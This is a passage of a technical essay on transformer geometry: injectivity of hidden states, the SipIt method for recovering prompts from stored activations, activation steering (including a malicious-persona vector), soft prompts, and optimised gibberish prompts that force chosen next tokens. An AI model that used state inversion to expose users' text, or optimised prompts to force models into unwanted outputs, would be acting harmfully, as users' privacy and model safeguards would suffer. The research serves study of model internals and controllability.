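To extend this to billions of parameters, the proof uses a property called real-analyticity. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a power series c₀ + c₁z + c₂z² + … . Polynomials and exponentials have this property, and sums, products and compositions preserve it, as do quotients whose denominator is never zero. Transformer layers consist of such operations, provided that the MLP has a smooth activation function, as Llama's does. ReLU doesn't qualify because it has a corner at zero. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their states is therefore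 a real-analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.

To show that the distance isn't zero everywhere, it is enough to find one parameter setting for each pair of prompts that makes it nonzero. If the last tokens differ, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off all the layers and give the two tokens different embedding vectors. If the lengths differ, they give the two final positions different vectors. If both the length and the last token are the same, they build an attention head that copies information from the first position where the prompts differ. Each pair therefore has zero distance with probability zero, and since there are only finitely many pairs up to a maximum length, the probability that any of them has zero distance is also zero.

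The proof also shows that training almost surely doesn't move the weights into a collision. Outside a set of measure zero, a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend parameter space locally, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Weights that began with a continuous distribution therefore still have one after any finite number of steps, so they avoid collisions with probability one. The proof covers gradient descent with step sizes below 1, on single examples or batches, but not Adam, which most developers of large models use. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) extends the result to other training algorithms under assumptions it describes as mild.

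Nikolaou and colleagues also searched six trained models for collisions. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all five billion pairs. They counted any distance below one millionth as a collision and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through the layers and 0.620 apart after the last layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each and compared the resulting states. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, they compared 343 billion pairs and found no collisions. They also found none after rounding the weights to eight or four bits, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* found none after rounding the states themselves to eight bits.

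These searches are weaker evidence for injectivity than their size suggests. If a model assigned each text one of the 2^65,536 storable states at random, five billion comparisons would almost certainly find no match, even if every state belonged to thousands of texts. The distances between states are more informative, because they show that the states of ordinary prompts aren't crowded together at the last layer.

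### Recovering the text

If no two prompts share a state, the states identify the text. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in an algorithm called SipIt, which takes the states at one layer for every position and recovers the text from left to right. At the first position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the observed state, then keeps that token and does the same at the next position. This works because a state depends only on its own token and the earlier ones. A ten-token text needs at most ten passes through the vocabulary, or about 1.3 million trials for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas trying every ten-token text would take about 10⁵¹ trials.

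In practice, SipIt needs far fewer trials, because it uses the slope of the mismatch to choose which tokens to try next. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, some of them random strings, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds. Trying the tokens in random order took more than an hour. On 50 ten-token prompts in a version of Llama 3.1 8B with four-bit weights, SipIt again recovered every token, trying about 270 tokens per position, or 0.21 percent of the vocabulary. It tolerates noise in the states as long as the noise is less than half the smallest distance between the states of two candidate tokens. Anyone who stores a model's states is therefore effectively storing the user's text.

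SipIt needs the states at all positions. In theory, the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave it to future work to find an efficient way to recover the prompt from that state.

Injectivity means that each state comes from at most one prompt. The counting argument shows that the map from prompts to states isn't surjective, so some states don't come from any prompt. SipIt is still useful for studying steering because it can search for a prompt that matches a steered state.

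### Can steering land on a prompt's state?

In the usual form of activation steering, researchers choose a layer, a vector v and a strength λ, and replace the state x at every position with x + λv. They often find v by the difference-of-means method, which takes the difference between the average state over prompts that have some property and the average state over prompts that lack it.

In the toy model with w = 0.5, the three prompts that end in B have an average state of (0.97, 1.08), and the three that end in A have an average of (1.3, 0.42). The difference is (−0.33, 0.67). Adding it to the state of A gives (0.67, 1.17), which isn't the state of any prompt. Other vectors behave differently:

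| Vector added to A's state | Result | Prompt with that state | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | A | 38% |
| (0.3, 0.3) | (1.3, 0.8) | None | 38% |
| (−0.33, 0.67) | (0.67, 1.17) | None | 62% |
| (0.2, 0) | (1.2, 0.5) | AA | 33% |

A vector picked at random from the plane would have no chance of hitting one of the six points, but (0.2, 0) hits AA because it equals the difference between the two position vectors.

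*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) examines whether steering a real transformer can produce a state that some prompt also produces. It considers random steering vectors, difference-of-means vectors and vectors built to force a match. When steering affects one layer, a counting argument is enough to rule out a match for random vectors. A random vector is not one of the finitely many that lead from a given state to the states of prompts of limited length.

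Difference-of-means vectors need the theorem, because the same weights produce both the vector and the states that the steered state might match. The squared distance between the steered state and the candidate prompt's state is again a real-analytic function of the parameters. Mishra and colleagues construct parameters for which it isn't zero, so a match has probability zero over the random initial weights. Their construction assumes that the contrasting prompts vary in length, and that the prompts in a group never all have the same token at the same position. Taken literally, the second assumption often fails, because software usually puts the same special token at the start of every prompt, and chat models also have fixed tokens at the end. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless regard both assumptions as true of all practical prompt sets. A different construction might avoid the second one.

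A vector built to force a match always succeeds once. If x is the state of one prompt and x′ the state of another, then v = x′ − x turns the first into the second. According to the third theorem, the two runs almost surely diverge at the next token. With steering at a single layer, they would stay together only if

(next x′) − (next x) = x′ − x,

and nothing in a typical transformer keeps this difference constant.

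The argument about measure zero doesn't apply to the toy model. Adding (0, 0.5) turns the state of A into that of B, and adding the same vector turns the state of AA into that of BB. The match holds for every choice of the twelve parameters, because the toy layer is linear and gives all positions equal attention. The squared distance at the second token is therefore always zero. The proof must construct parameters that separate the two runs, which a real attention head makes possible.

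### Searching for prompts that match steered states

Mishra and colleagues tested three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They ran ten prompts with each of two steering vectors, one connected with declining requests and the other with a malicious persona. SipIt recovered the original text from the unsteered states, but with the steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

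This failure is limited evidence. A prompt's first state has one possible value per token in the vocabulary, which gives at most a few hundred thousand points in a space of around a thousand dimensions or more. Steering moves the first state along with all the others, so an exact match there would have been surprising. The test also considers only prompts with the same number of tokens as the original.

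When Mishra and colleagues picked the token whose state was closest to the steered state at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, with small errors in some cases, even at high steering strengths. When they ran the model on these reconstructed prompts, it always behaved as it does without steering. The steered state was therefore usually closer to the original prompt's state than to that of any other token tried, yet it led to different text. In Janiak and colleagues' terms, steering had moved the state into another cell without bringing it close to another prompt of the same length.

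To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues placed between 1 and 64 examples before the question and measured the distance between the resulting unsteered states and the steered ones. If examples worked like steering, this distance should have shrunk as they added more. In the Llama model, it was smallest with no examples and grew with each increase in their number. In the other two models, and in a Llama version with four-bit weights, it rose only slightly. Any long prefix changes the later states, so some of the increase may reflect the prompt's length rather than its content. The result is evidence against reaching steered states by adding examples, but Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might still reach them.

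### Near misses

Neither theorem rules out a prompt that produces almost the same state as steering. Mishra and colleagues leave to future work whether such prompts exist. In practice, this matters more than whether a prompt can match the steered state exactly, because a small enough difference has no noticeable effect on the output. In the toy model, for example, no prompt produces the state (0.67, 1.17) reached by steering with the difference-of-means vector, but the prompt AB produces a state only 0.09 away. The model gives B a probability of 63 percent after AB, compared with 62 percent after steering.

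The number of possible prompts sets a rough limit on how closely their states can cover the latent space of Llama 3.1 8B. In this 4,096-dimensional space, a ball of radius R has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ times the volume of a ball of radius R/2. For every point in the larger ball to have a prompt's state within R/2, there must be at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ prompts, so some of them must be at least 242 tokens long. For a distance of R/10, the minimum is about 800 tokens. The states of short prompts therefore can't come near most of the ball. There are enough long prompts, but their states may bunch together in the occupied set instead of spreading out.

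No prompt, however long, can produce a state longer than a certain bound, so some of the space is out of reach even approximately. The longest row of the embedding table limits the length of the vector that the stream starts with. Normalisation limits the length of every vector that a layer receives, which limits what attention and the MLP can add to the stream, and the number of layers is fixed. Steering can exceed the bound with a large enough λ, but it may stop being useful long before that point. Mishra and colleagues found that doubling the strength of the persona vector turned the output of two of their three models into garbage.

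A model can also behave the same way from a different state. In the toy model, adding (0.3, 0.3) to the state raises both logits equally, so the probabilities don't change, even though no prompt produces the new state. In Llama, the final normalisation discards the length of the last state, so doubling that state has practically no effect on the next word. In a more realistic case, Mishra and colleagues asked the Llama model to copy a text it had earlier written under steering. It reproduced the text word for word, but its states at those words didn't match the steered ones.

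Mishra and colleagues conclude that success with steering is not evidence that a prompt could produce the same behaviour. This is right, because steering and prompting need separate tests. But the lack of a prompt that produces the exact state reached by steering is also not evidence that prompts can't produce the behaviour.

### Collisions in a real computer

The theorems concern exact real numbers, but computers round them. By the earlier count, possible prompts of 3,863 tokens outnumber the values that one Llama 3.1 8B state can store by about 16,000 to one, so at every layer at least two of these prompts must share a state. This follows from the model's dimensions alone. Storing each number in 32 bits would only raise the required length to 7,725 tokens, still well within the model's limit.

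This means that a trained model running on a real computer isn't literally injective at a single position, though it doesn't mean that anyone could find a colliding pair of prompts by searching. It is consistent with Nikolaou and colleagues, who name rounding as one way to create collisions. Two prompts that collide at the last layer give exactly the same probabilities for the next token. Their later predictions may still differ, because attention also uses the states at earlier positions, which can differ. Rounding also means we can't be certain that no prompt produces a steered state, because the theorem on steering covers only exact arithmetic.

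Some different prompts produce the same internal state even in exact arithmetic and whatever the model's parameters are. In a model with rotary positions, such as Llama, this happens when the prompts repeat a single token different numbers of times, without the usual start token. Every position begins with the same embedding and therefore has the same value vector in the first layer. Rotation affects only queries and keys, so the attention weights can vary between positions, but a weighted average of identical vectors is always that same vector. Attention therefore adds the same result at every position, and so does the MLP. The second layer then receives identical states, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. One copy of the token and a hundred thousand copies end in the same state. Llama 3.1 8B accepts about 16.8 billion prompts of this kind, which share only 128,256 states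 at each layer.

*Know Your Limits* (2025) applies the same reasoning to repeated embeddings but adds that rotary positions make the embedding at each position unique. Rotary positions don't do this in Llama's design, because it does not rotate the value vectors.

These prompts don't contradict the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, because it covers only transformers that add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, as GPT-2 does. Their proof uses these vectors to separate prompts of different lengths. The theorem therefore doesn't cover rotary models, although Llama was among the models they tested. Mishra and colleagues' third theorem has the same limitation. In a rotary model without a start token, the vector that turns the state of "yes" into the state of "no" also turns the state of any longer run of "yes" into that of a run of "no".

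The start token removes the exact collision, because its value vector differs from that of the repeated token. But its share of the attention shrinks as the run grows. With equal attention to every position, it gets 1/1,001 after a thousand copies and 1/1,002 after one more, a difference of about a millionth, which rounding can easily erase. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) proves that, for a class of transformers with rounded arithmetic, long runs of one token end in identical states, so one more copy doesn't change the prediction. This happens because rounding eventually cancels each addition to a running total. In a format with eight binary digits of precision, a total that grows by 1 stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Adding at higher precision delays this effect.

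### Replacing tokens with free vectors

Prompts cannot produce some internal states because the vocabulary is limited, not because the layers rule those states out. Nikolaou and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Jiang and Haghtalab that the building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective. This result is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' conclusion because it concerns layers that receive arbitrary vectors. If every layer is surjective, so is the whole stack, and for any desired set of states there is a set of input vectors that produces it. But a prompt can only supply vectors that are rows of the embedding table, and most of these input vectors are not.

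A soft prompt uses this freedom. A researcher places several free vectors at the input in place of words and adjusts them by gradient descent while the weights stay fixed. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) replaced the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, with 128 such vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of their models, these vectors contain 524,288 adjustable numbers. An ordinary prompt of 128 tokens can be specified with only about 2,200 bits. Prefix tuning, a related method, usually supplies trained keys and values to the attention heads in every layer.

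How free vectors affect the words after them follows from the formula for attention. Let β be the share of a head's attention that goes to the prefix. In the first layer, the head's output at a later word is:

(1 − β) × (output without the prefix) + β × (weighted average of what the prefix contributes)

Suppose a head in the first layer gave "Massachusetts" a share of 0.7 and "capital" a share of 0.1. If the prefix takes half of the attention, these shares fall to 0.35 and 0.05, but their ratio is still seven to one. No prefix can change that ratio in this layer, but fine-tuning the head's query and key matrices can. In later layers the ratio can change, because the prefix has already altered the states from which the head computes it. The same formula holds for a prefix of ordinary words, so a soft prompt works by the same mechanism but can make a far wider range of contributions.

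The bound on the length of states also applies to soft prompts. The free vectors can take any value at their own positions, but they affect a later fixed word only through attention, whose output is limited. A soft prompt can therefore reach states that no text reaches, but it can't reproduce every effect of steering.

In a small trial, Mishra and colleagues used prefix tuning to train prefixes of 1 to 15 free vectors to imitate steered answers. Even the best prefix for each prompt failed to reproduce the steered text, and replacing its vectors with the nearest real tokens brought back the ordinary answer. They describe these experiments as preliminary, and the failure might be due to the training procedure or the short prefix. Their theorem doesn't cover soft prompts like these.

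Hu and colleagues had more success translating soft prompts back into words. They told a model to love a certain animal, had it write 10,000 number sequences, and searched for the instruction that best explained the numbers. Their method trains a soft prompt on the sequences, then asks the same model to put that soft prompt into words. It builds up the wording one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that fit the sequences best. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered text named the right animal. When used as a prompt, the text made the model name that animal as its favourite 88 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the original instruction and 4 percent for no instruction.

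In theory, only the original instruction fits such data perfectly. Hu and colleagues extend the injectivity theorem from states to output probabilities, so two different prompts almost surely never produce exactly the same probabilities. Other texts can come close, however. The average error was 0.410 for the original instruction, 0.437 for the recovered ones and 0.523 for an empty prompt. Several methods that search directly over tokens found gibberish prompts with errors between 0.45 and 0.47, none of which named the animal. A prompt can therefore closely reproduce a behaviour without resembling the prompt that caused it, and such a prompt can be hard to find.

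Hu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with steering instead of an instruction, using three models and nine animals. The recovered prompts still sometimes named the animal, but much less reliably and in less fluent language. In about a third of the runs, the search found a text that named the animal but rejected it because a more general text fitted the numbers better. Hu and colleagues suspect that prompts are less expressive than direct changes to a model and can capture only part of them. The successful runs still show that words can reproduce some effects of steering, even though the theorem almost rules out an exact match between the states.

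## Which outputs the space and the prompt can produce

A state affects the text only through the tokens it leads to, and many states lead to the same token. Some outputs may have no state that leads to them. Even when a state would lead to a given output, a prompt has to produce that state or one close enough to it.

### From states to tokens

The simplest case is greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the token with the highest logit. This rule divides the latent space at the last layer into cells, one for each token that can have the highest logit. If x is the state after the final normalisation and g(t) is the unembedding vector of token t, the cell for "Boston" contains every x for which x·g(Boston) exceeds x·g(t) for every other token t. The average of two states in a cell also satisfies that cell's inequalities, so each cell is a single piece without holes.

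*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) plots a slice of the last-layer latent space of Qwen-2 0.5B, divided into cells by the token that greedy decoding picks. The slice passes through the final states of the prompts "The quick brown fox", "https://" and "In a distant future", which lie in the cells for "jumps", "www" and a comma. Replacing a last-layer state with another from the same cell doesn't change the output under greedy decoding, because both give the same next token and later positions use only the states of earlier layers.

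### The softmax bottleneck

Sampling depends on the probability of every token, and the width of the space limits which distributions the model can produce. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unembedding computes 128,256 logits as a linear function of a state's 4,096 numbers, so the logits can vary in at most 4,096 independent ways. An arbitrary distribution over the vocabulary has 128,255 free numbers, one fewer than the number of tokens because probabilities add up to 1. The distributions the model can produce therefore form a surface with about 3 percent as many dimensions, which has zero volume within the set of all distributions.

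Yang and colleagues named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). Suppose a model has width 1 and three tokens, A, B and C, with unembedding values 1, 0 and −1. A state x gives them the logits x, 0 and −x, so their probabilities are proportional to eˣ, 1 and e⁻ˣ. The probability of A times that of C therefore always equals the square of the probability of B. If the true probabilities are 45 percent for A, 10 percent for B and 45 percent for C, no state can produce them, because 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.2 and 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01. The closest the model can get is x = 0, which gives each token a probability of one third.

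Perfectly parallel concept directions would impose a similar constraint. If the vector from "king" to "queen" were an exact positive multiple of the vector from "man" to "woman", no context could make both "queen" more likely than "king" and "man" more likely than "woman". In real models these vectors are only roughly parallel, so some contexts may be able to do both.

The general condition uses a table of the true log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token. The table's rank is its number of linearly independent rows. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) explains that the table of a model's logits has a rank of at most d, the model's width. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by at most 1. A model can therefore match the true probabilities in every context only if the true table has a rank of at most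 d + 1. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that the rank for natural language is much higher.

However, a model can come very close to an exact match without achieving one, and the practical evidence is mixed. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) reports that the constraint worsened language models' predictions in the original work, but that a low-rank output layer cut a 2013 speech recogniser's parameters by 30 to 50 percent without increasing its errors.

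*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that expressivity is only part of the problem, because the rank limit alone doesn't restrict which token can be ranked most likely. The paper calls the unembedding a gradient bottleneck because, during training, the error in 128,256 logits passes back through it as only 4,096 numbers. Much of the information about how to correct the logits therefore never reaches the layers below. On this view, some distributions may be hard to learn even though the model could represent them.

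### Tokens that can never come first

The rank limit doesn't prevent any token from coming first, but a particular set of weights can. In the example with width 1, the probability of B always lies between those of A and C, so B can tie for first place but never win. For a less extreme case, take a model with width 2 and these unembedding vectors:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 0), C = (0, 1), D = (0, −1), E = (0.2, 0.2)

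A state (a, b) gives E the logit 0.2(a + b). The largest of the other four logits is the larger of |a| and |b|, and a + b is at most twice that number, so E's logit is at most 0.4 times it. E's probability peaks at 21 percent, at about (0.42, 0.42), where A and C have 27 percent each. Making the state longer in the same direction increases their lead, and at (3, 3) E has less than 8 percent.

E can't come first because it lies inside the convex hull of the other vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For instance, E = 0.5A + 0.3B + 0.2C. Its logit is therefore always the same weighted average of the logits of A, B and C, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If E were (0.6, 0.6), it would lie outside the hull and come first at the state (1, 1). If all the vectors lay on a circle, every token would have a cell, however many tokens there were, because each would have the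 highest logit in a direction of its own.

Greedy decoding can never produce E, but sampling can produce it at any point in the text. The possible rankings are also limited. As a state turns through a full circle, it passes through each of the ten two-token ties twice, so at most 20 of the 120 orderings of these five tokens can occur. For four tokens in two dimensions, Grivas and colleagues give 12 of 24 orderings. Some output layers also add a fixed offset, or bias, to each logit. In the example with width 1, an offset of 1 for B would give B the highest logit whenever x is between −1 and 1.

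Grivas and colleagues looked for such tokens in real models. For each token, they started with a state equal to its unembedding vector. If a different token came first, they reflected the state across the boundary between the two tokens and tried again, up to 2,500 times. If the token still hadn't come first, they used a slower exact method that either found a state that put it first or proved that no such state existed with every coordinate between −100 and 100.

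None of the seven language models tested, which included BERT and GPT-2, had a token that could never be the most probable output, and the search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Thirteen of 143 translation models had such tokens, and all 13 came from one group of 32 models with a width of 512 and an offset in the output layer. The affected tokens were mostly single characters and noisy fragments, and only two were word stems. Demeter and colleagues had earlier found that in small language models the problem began to fade as the width approached 200.

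The problem should be rare in wider models too, judging by the geometry of random vectors. At a width of 4,096, a random direction will typically have a cosine of at most about 0.07 with any of 128,000 others. A state pointing in the same direction as a token's vector would therefore rank that token first, unless the vector was less than about a fourteenth as long as some of the others. Trained vectors aren't random, so this is only a rough guide to Llama 3.1 8B. Grivas and colleagues also allowed any state within the limits of their search, including states that no prompt produces.

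### Which next tokens a prompt can produce

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) borrows its terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. The paper places a prompt of up to k tokens before a fixed text. The reachable output set of that text contains every output the model can produce under greedy decoding when given such a prompt. The prompt's own tokens don't count as output. The model would be fully controllable if the reachable output set of every fixed text contained every possible text.

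Because nobody can check every text, they defined a statistical version. For a collection of openings x, each with a desired output y, a model is k-ε controllable if

P(y is not reachable from x with at most k prompt tokens) ≤ ε

They also proved a limit for a single attention layer. It follows from the earlier formula for the effect of a prefix, where β is the share of attention that goes to the prompt. For the layer's output at a position in the opening to equal a desired vector, the prompt has to cancel the part of the original output that is perpendicular to that vector. With |y⊥| for the length of this part, no prompt of k tokens can succeed if

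|y⊥| > k × (e^α / g) × σM

Here σM is the maximum length of a prompt token's contribution. Before the attention weights are scaled to add up to 1, e^α is the maximum weight of one prompt token and g is the total weight of the opening's own tokens. The right-hand side comes from the ratio β/(1 − β), which can't exceed k × e^α/g.

For example, suppose the perpendicular part has length 3, contributions have a length of at most 1, and each prompt token can get at most half the total weight of the opening. Five prompt tokens can cancel a length of at most 2.5, so no five-token prompt works. Six tokens can cancel at most 3, but a suitable six-token prompt may still not exist. The limit assumes the best possible fit between prompt and opening, and it leaves out the MLPs and all other layers.

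The experiments used openings of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For prompts of up to three tokens, Bhargava and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary, kept the best one, and repeated the search for a token to put in front of it. For prompts of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient, which starts from random tokens and replaces one at a time. For each replacement, it uses the slope of the error to suggest candidates, tests several hundred and keeps the best. The table shows how often they found a prompt of at most ten tokens.

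| Model | Actual next token | One of the 75 likeliest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7b | 97.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama-7b | 98.6% | 85.5% |
| Falcon-40b | 97.0% | 85.7% |

The first column is weaker evidence than the second, because its targets are the actual next tokens, which are often the model's first choice anyway. The second column covers only 25 different openings, though, or ten for Falcon-40b. In the hardest test, with targets drawn from the full range of likelihood, the search succeeded for 46 percent of 616 targets in Falcon-7b. Adding four or fewer prompt tokens made some of the least likely tokens the most likely, and a target's original rank had little relation to the length of the prompt it needed. A token's low probability after one text is therefore weak evidence that the model can't produce it.

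For the other 54 percent, either no ten-token prompt exists or the search missed it. The results are therefore lower bounds on what prompts can do, and there may be no practical way to find the true figures. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether a prompt of limited length produces a given answer is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed prompt, but no known method can always quickly find one or show that none exists. The proof uses transformers specially built to encode logic puzzles, so trained models might be easier to search.

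The successful prompts are also optimised strings that few people would type. These experiments don't show how likely a model is to write one itself.

### From one token to a long text

Control over the next token doesn't guarantee control over a long text, because one prompt has to produce all of its tokens. Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces a single text. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 128,256 of the eleven-token texts that could follow a given opening. Each additional token in the text divides this upper limit by another 128,256.

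Sampling doesn't change this much. For any prompt, at most 100 texts can have a probability of 1 percent or more, because the probabilities add up to 1. Yu and colleagues use a similar counting argument to prove that every model has some long answers that no sufficiently shorter prompt can produce. Meyer and colleagues note that if sampling produces a text more than half the time, greedy decoding produces it too, because each of its tokens must have a probability above 50 percent.

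But almost all the texts in this count are gibberish. A short request can produce a long poem the model has memorized, and a prompt can contain the desired text along with an instruction to copy it. Counting shows that short prompts can't produce every text, but it doesn't show that there is any particular text someone would want that they can't produce.

Yu and colleagues also prove that a short prompt's average effect per token tends to zero as the answer grows, because the answer's own tokens take up more and more of the attention. But the theorem compares predictions for the same answer with and without the prompt, so it doesn't measure how the prompt changes which answer the model produces. If a prompt asks for French, for example, the first French words make more French likely even without the prompt. The prompt can therefore determine the language of the whole answer while having little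 direct effect on its later tokens.

If a prompt is long enough, the model gives a particular answer nearly the same probability for any two questions with the same length and last token, because the question gets too little attention. The length required depends on the model's weights. An attention head that scores one token 10 points higher than the rest gives it about 22,000 times the attention weight of any other, so a question or instruction can remain influential even in a very long text.

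Replacing the prompt's tokens with free vectors allows far more outputs. By the earlier count of bits, one free vector in Llama could single out any text of about 3,860 tokens, while one ordinary prompt token can single out only one other token. Meyer and colleagues derive a limit of this kind from the width d, the greatest length r of a vector and the smallest difference ε that the model can distinguish. With |V| for the size of the vocabulary, m free vectors can produce every text of n tokens only if

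n ≤ m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln|V|

Beyond this length, the share of texts that the vectors can produce falls exponentially. To test this prediction, they trained one to five free vectors to make a model reproduce exactly either a passage from an old book or a string of random tokens. The success rate stayed high up to a certain length, then fell sharply. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, that length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors, and it was longer for book passages than for random tokens.

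In the seven models compared, the formula allowed texts 8 to 20 times longer than training achieved. Better estimates of where states lie and how unequal the cells are reduced this factor to between 5 and 11. The paper's abstract describes the bound as tight to within a factor of 10, but two models slightly exceed that factor. Part of the gap may also come from training failing to find suitable vectors.

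An earlier paper, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), applies similar reasoning to many inputs at once. With enough inputs, a prefix of fixed length can't make the model produce an arbitrarily chosen output for each one.

Meyer and colleagues go further and argue that a transformer can produce only finitely many texts, however long the prompt. This requires the stronger assumption that the model can't distinguish two inputs whose vectors form sufficiently similar clouds. Even then, the length at which some texts become impossible grows exponentially with the model's width. At a width of 1,000, it exceeds 2^1,000 tokens, far more than any computer could hold.

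They illustrate this limit with models trained to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, whose accuracy fell abruptly on longer strings. But the theoretical limit is much too large to explain these failures. A more likely cause is that the models were trained only on short strings.

### Controlling a property instead of the exact text

Most users want an answer that is polite or brief rather than one exact string. In 2023, Soatto and colleagues studied which meanings a model can reach. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) says they concluded that any meaning is reachable in theory, though perhaps with negligible probability, and calls their assumptions strong. Bhargava and colleagues object that the analysis covers only "meaningful sentences" and so excludes the gibberish prompts that worked in their own experiments. Control theory can also describe changes to the model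 itself. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) discusses prompts alongside edits to a model's weights and interventions on its states.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measures a property of the output, such as its length or formality, over several turns of a conversation. A value is reachable from an initial prompt if some sequence of user messages leads to it. The model is controllable over a set of values if it can reach all of them from every initial prompt. For a continuous measure, the method divides the range into N intervals, because a finite number of tries can't reach every exact value.

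The method samples conversations instead of searching for the best prompts. If an interval has a probability of at least p, the chance of missing it in m independent conversations is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N intervals, the chance of missing at least one such interval is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. For ten intervals and p = 0.05, 104 conversations are enough to keep this chance below 5 percent.

The method works for any model and requires no access to its weights. But if an interval stays empty, this shows only that the sampled messages are unlikely to reach it. Cheng and colleagues overstate this result when they call the interval unreachable with high probability, because a rare or optimised message could still reach it.

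Cheng and colleagues found that language and image models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and that the results varied considerably between models and tasks. This is compatible with the 97 percent in the Wikitext experiments, which involved searching for a special prompt for each opening and required only one token to come out right. Cheng and colleagues tested whether sampled messages could reach a whole range of values from every starting point.

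## What a model reaches by continuing its own text

A model acts on its own when it continues an opening, such as a question, and nothing outside the model adds more text, changes its weights or edits its internal states. Most experiments in the previous section don't meet this definition, because a researcher searched for a special prompt or a user kept sending messages.

### What passes from one token to the next

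Each pass through the generation loop adds one token and a new column of states for it, computed from the first layer to the last. More than the text carries over from one token to the next. At each layer, the attention heads at the new position read keys and values from all earlier positions, and the software stores these keys and values so that the model needn't compute them again. In Llama 3.1 8B, the store holds 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, or 65,536 across all layers. For the longest input the model accepts, the store holds 8.6 billion numbers, slightly more than the model has parameters.

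The model can't send a result from a late layer back to an early one. A head in layer 21 reads keys and values computed from the states after layer 20, so information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but never down. Suppose that by layer 20, the state at the last word of "The capital of Massachusetts is" points to Boston. At the next position, layers 21 to 32 can use this result, but layers 1 to 20 receive it only if the program picks the token "Boston", whose embedding then enters at layer 1.

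That token carries at most 17 bits, and it doesn't include the probabilities the model assigned. The embedding of "Boston" is the same whether the model gave the word 84 percent or 30 percent. The middle layers at the earlier position may still hold traces of the alternatives, but later positions can read each layer's traces only from the next layer up.

As a result, a chain of steps that each depend on the previous one can't be longer than 32 layers, however long the text is, unless part of the chain passes through written tokens. This is one reason writing down intermediate results can help a model solve a problem.

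The text determines both the model's states and its stored keys and values. The states a model is likely to reach on its own are therefore those produced by the texts it is likely to write.

### What is possible and what is probable

Softmax gives every token some probability, so a model given only the start token could in principle write any prompt, including the gibberish that researchers find by search, and pass through the same states. In this sense the model can reach every state that a prompt can, which is a serious objection to the idea that a model's own text reaches fewer states than prompts do.

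The objection is correct about what is possible, but the probabilities can be extremely small. If the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to each token of a twenty-token prompt, given the tokens before it, the whole prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. A computer making a billion attempts per second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 23 trillion of producing it.

In practice, many texts are impossible to generate because most samplers discard unlikely tokens at each step, and a text that needs even one discarded token can't appear. Top-p sampling, a common method, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total and discards the rest. With a total of 90 percent, it would keep "Boston" (84 percent) and "a" (11 percent) from the earlier example and discard "the" (4 percent). A longer opening also rules out texts, because the model can only continue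 it.

The figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ is for one exact prompt, however, and many prompts may lead into the same small region of the latent space. If 10³⁸ prompts, each with that probability, led there, the model would enter the region one time in a hundred. That many prompts would be a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁰² texts of twenty tokens. A low probability for each known prompt is therefore not enough to show that the model rarely enters the region, and finding out how often it does requires sampling from the model and counting.

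Partial reach is thus mainly a matter of probability, which makes it a claim about a particular model, opening and sampler.

### Correct answers that a model doesn't write

A model may fail to write a correct answer even though its internal states distinguish that answer from wrong ones. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in chat-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected the model's answer under greedy decoding and 1,000 more sampled at temperature 1, then had a language model mark each one as right or wrong. If the correct answer from their dataset was not among them, they added it by hand.

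They measure knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks these answers. The score K for a question is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score. External knowledge relies only on the model's token probabilities. One external method uses the probability of writing the answer:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

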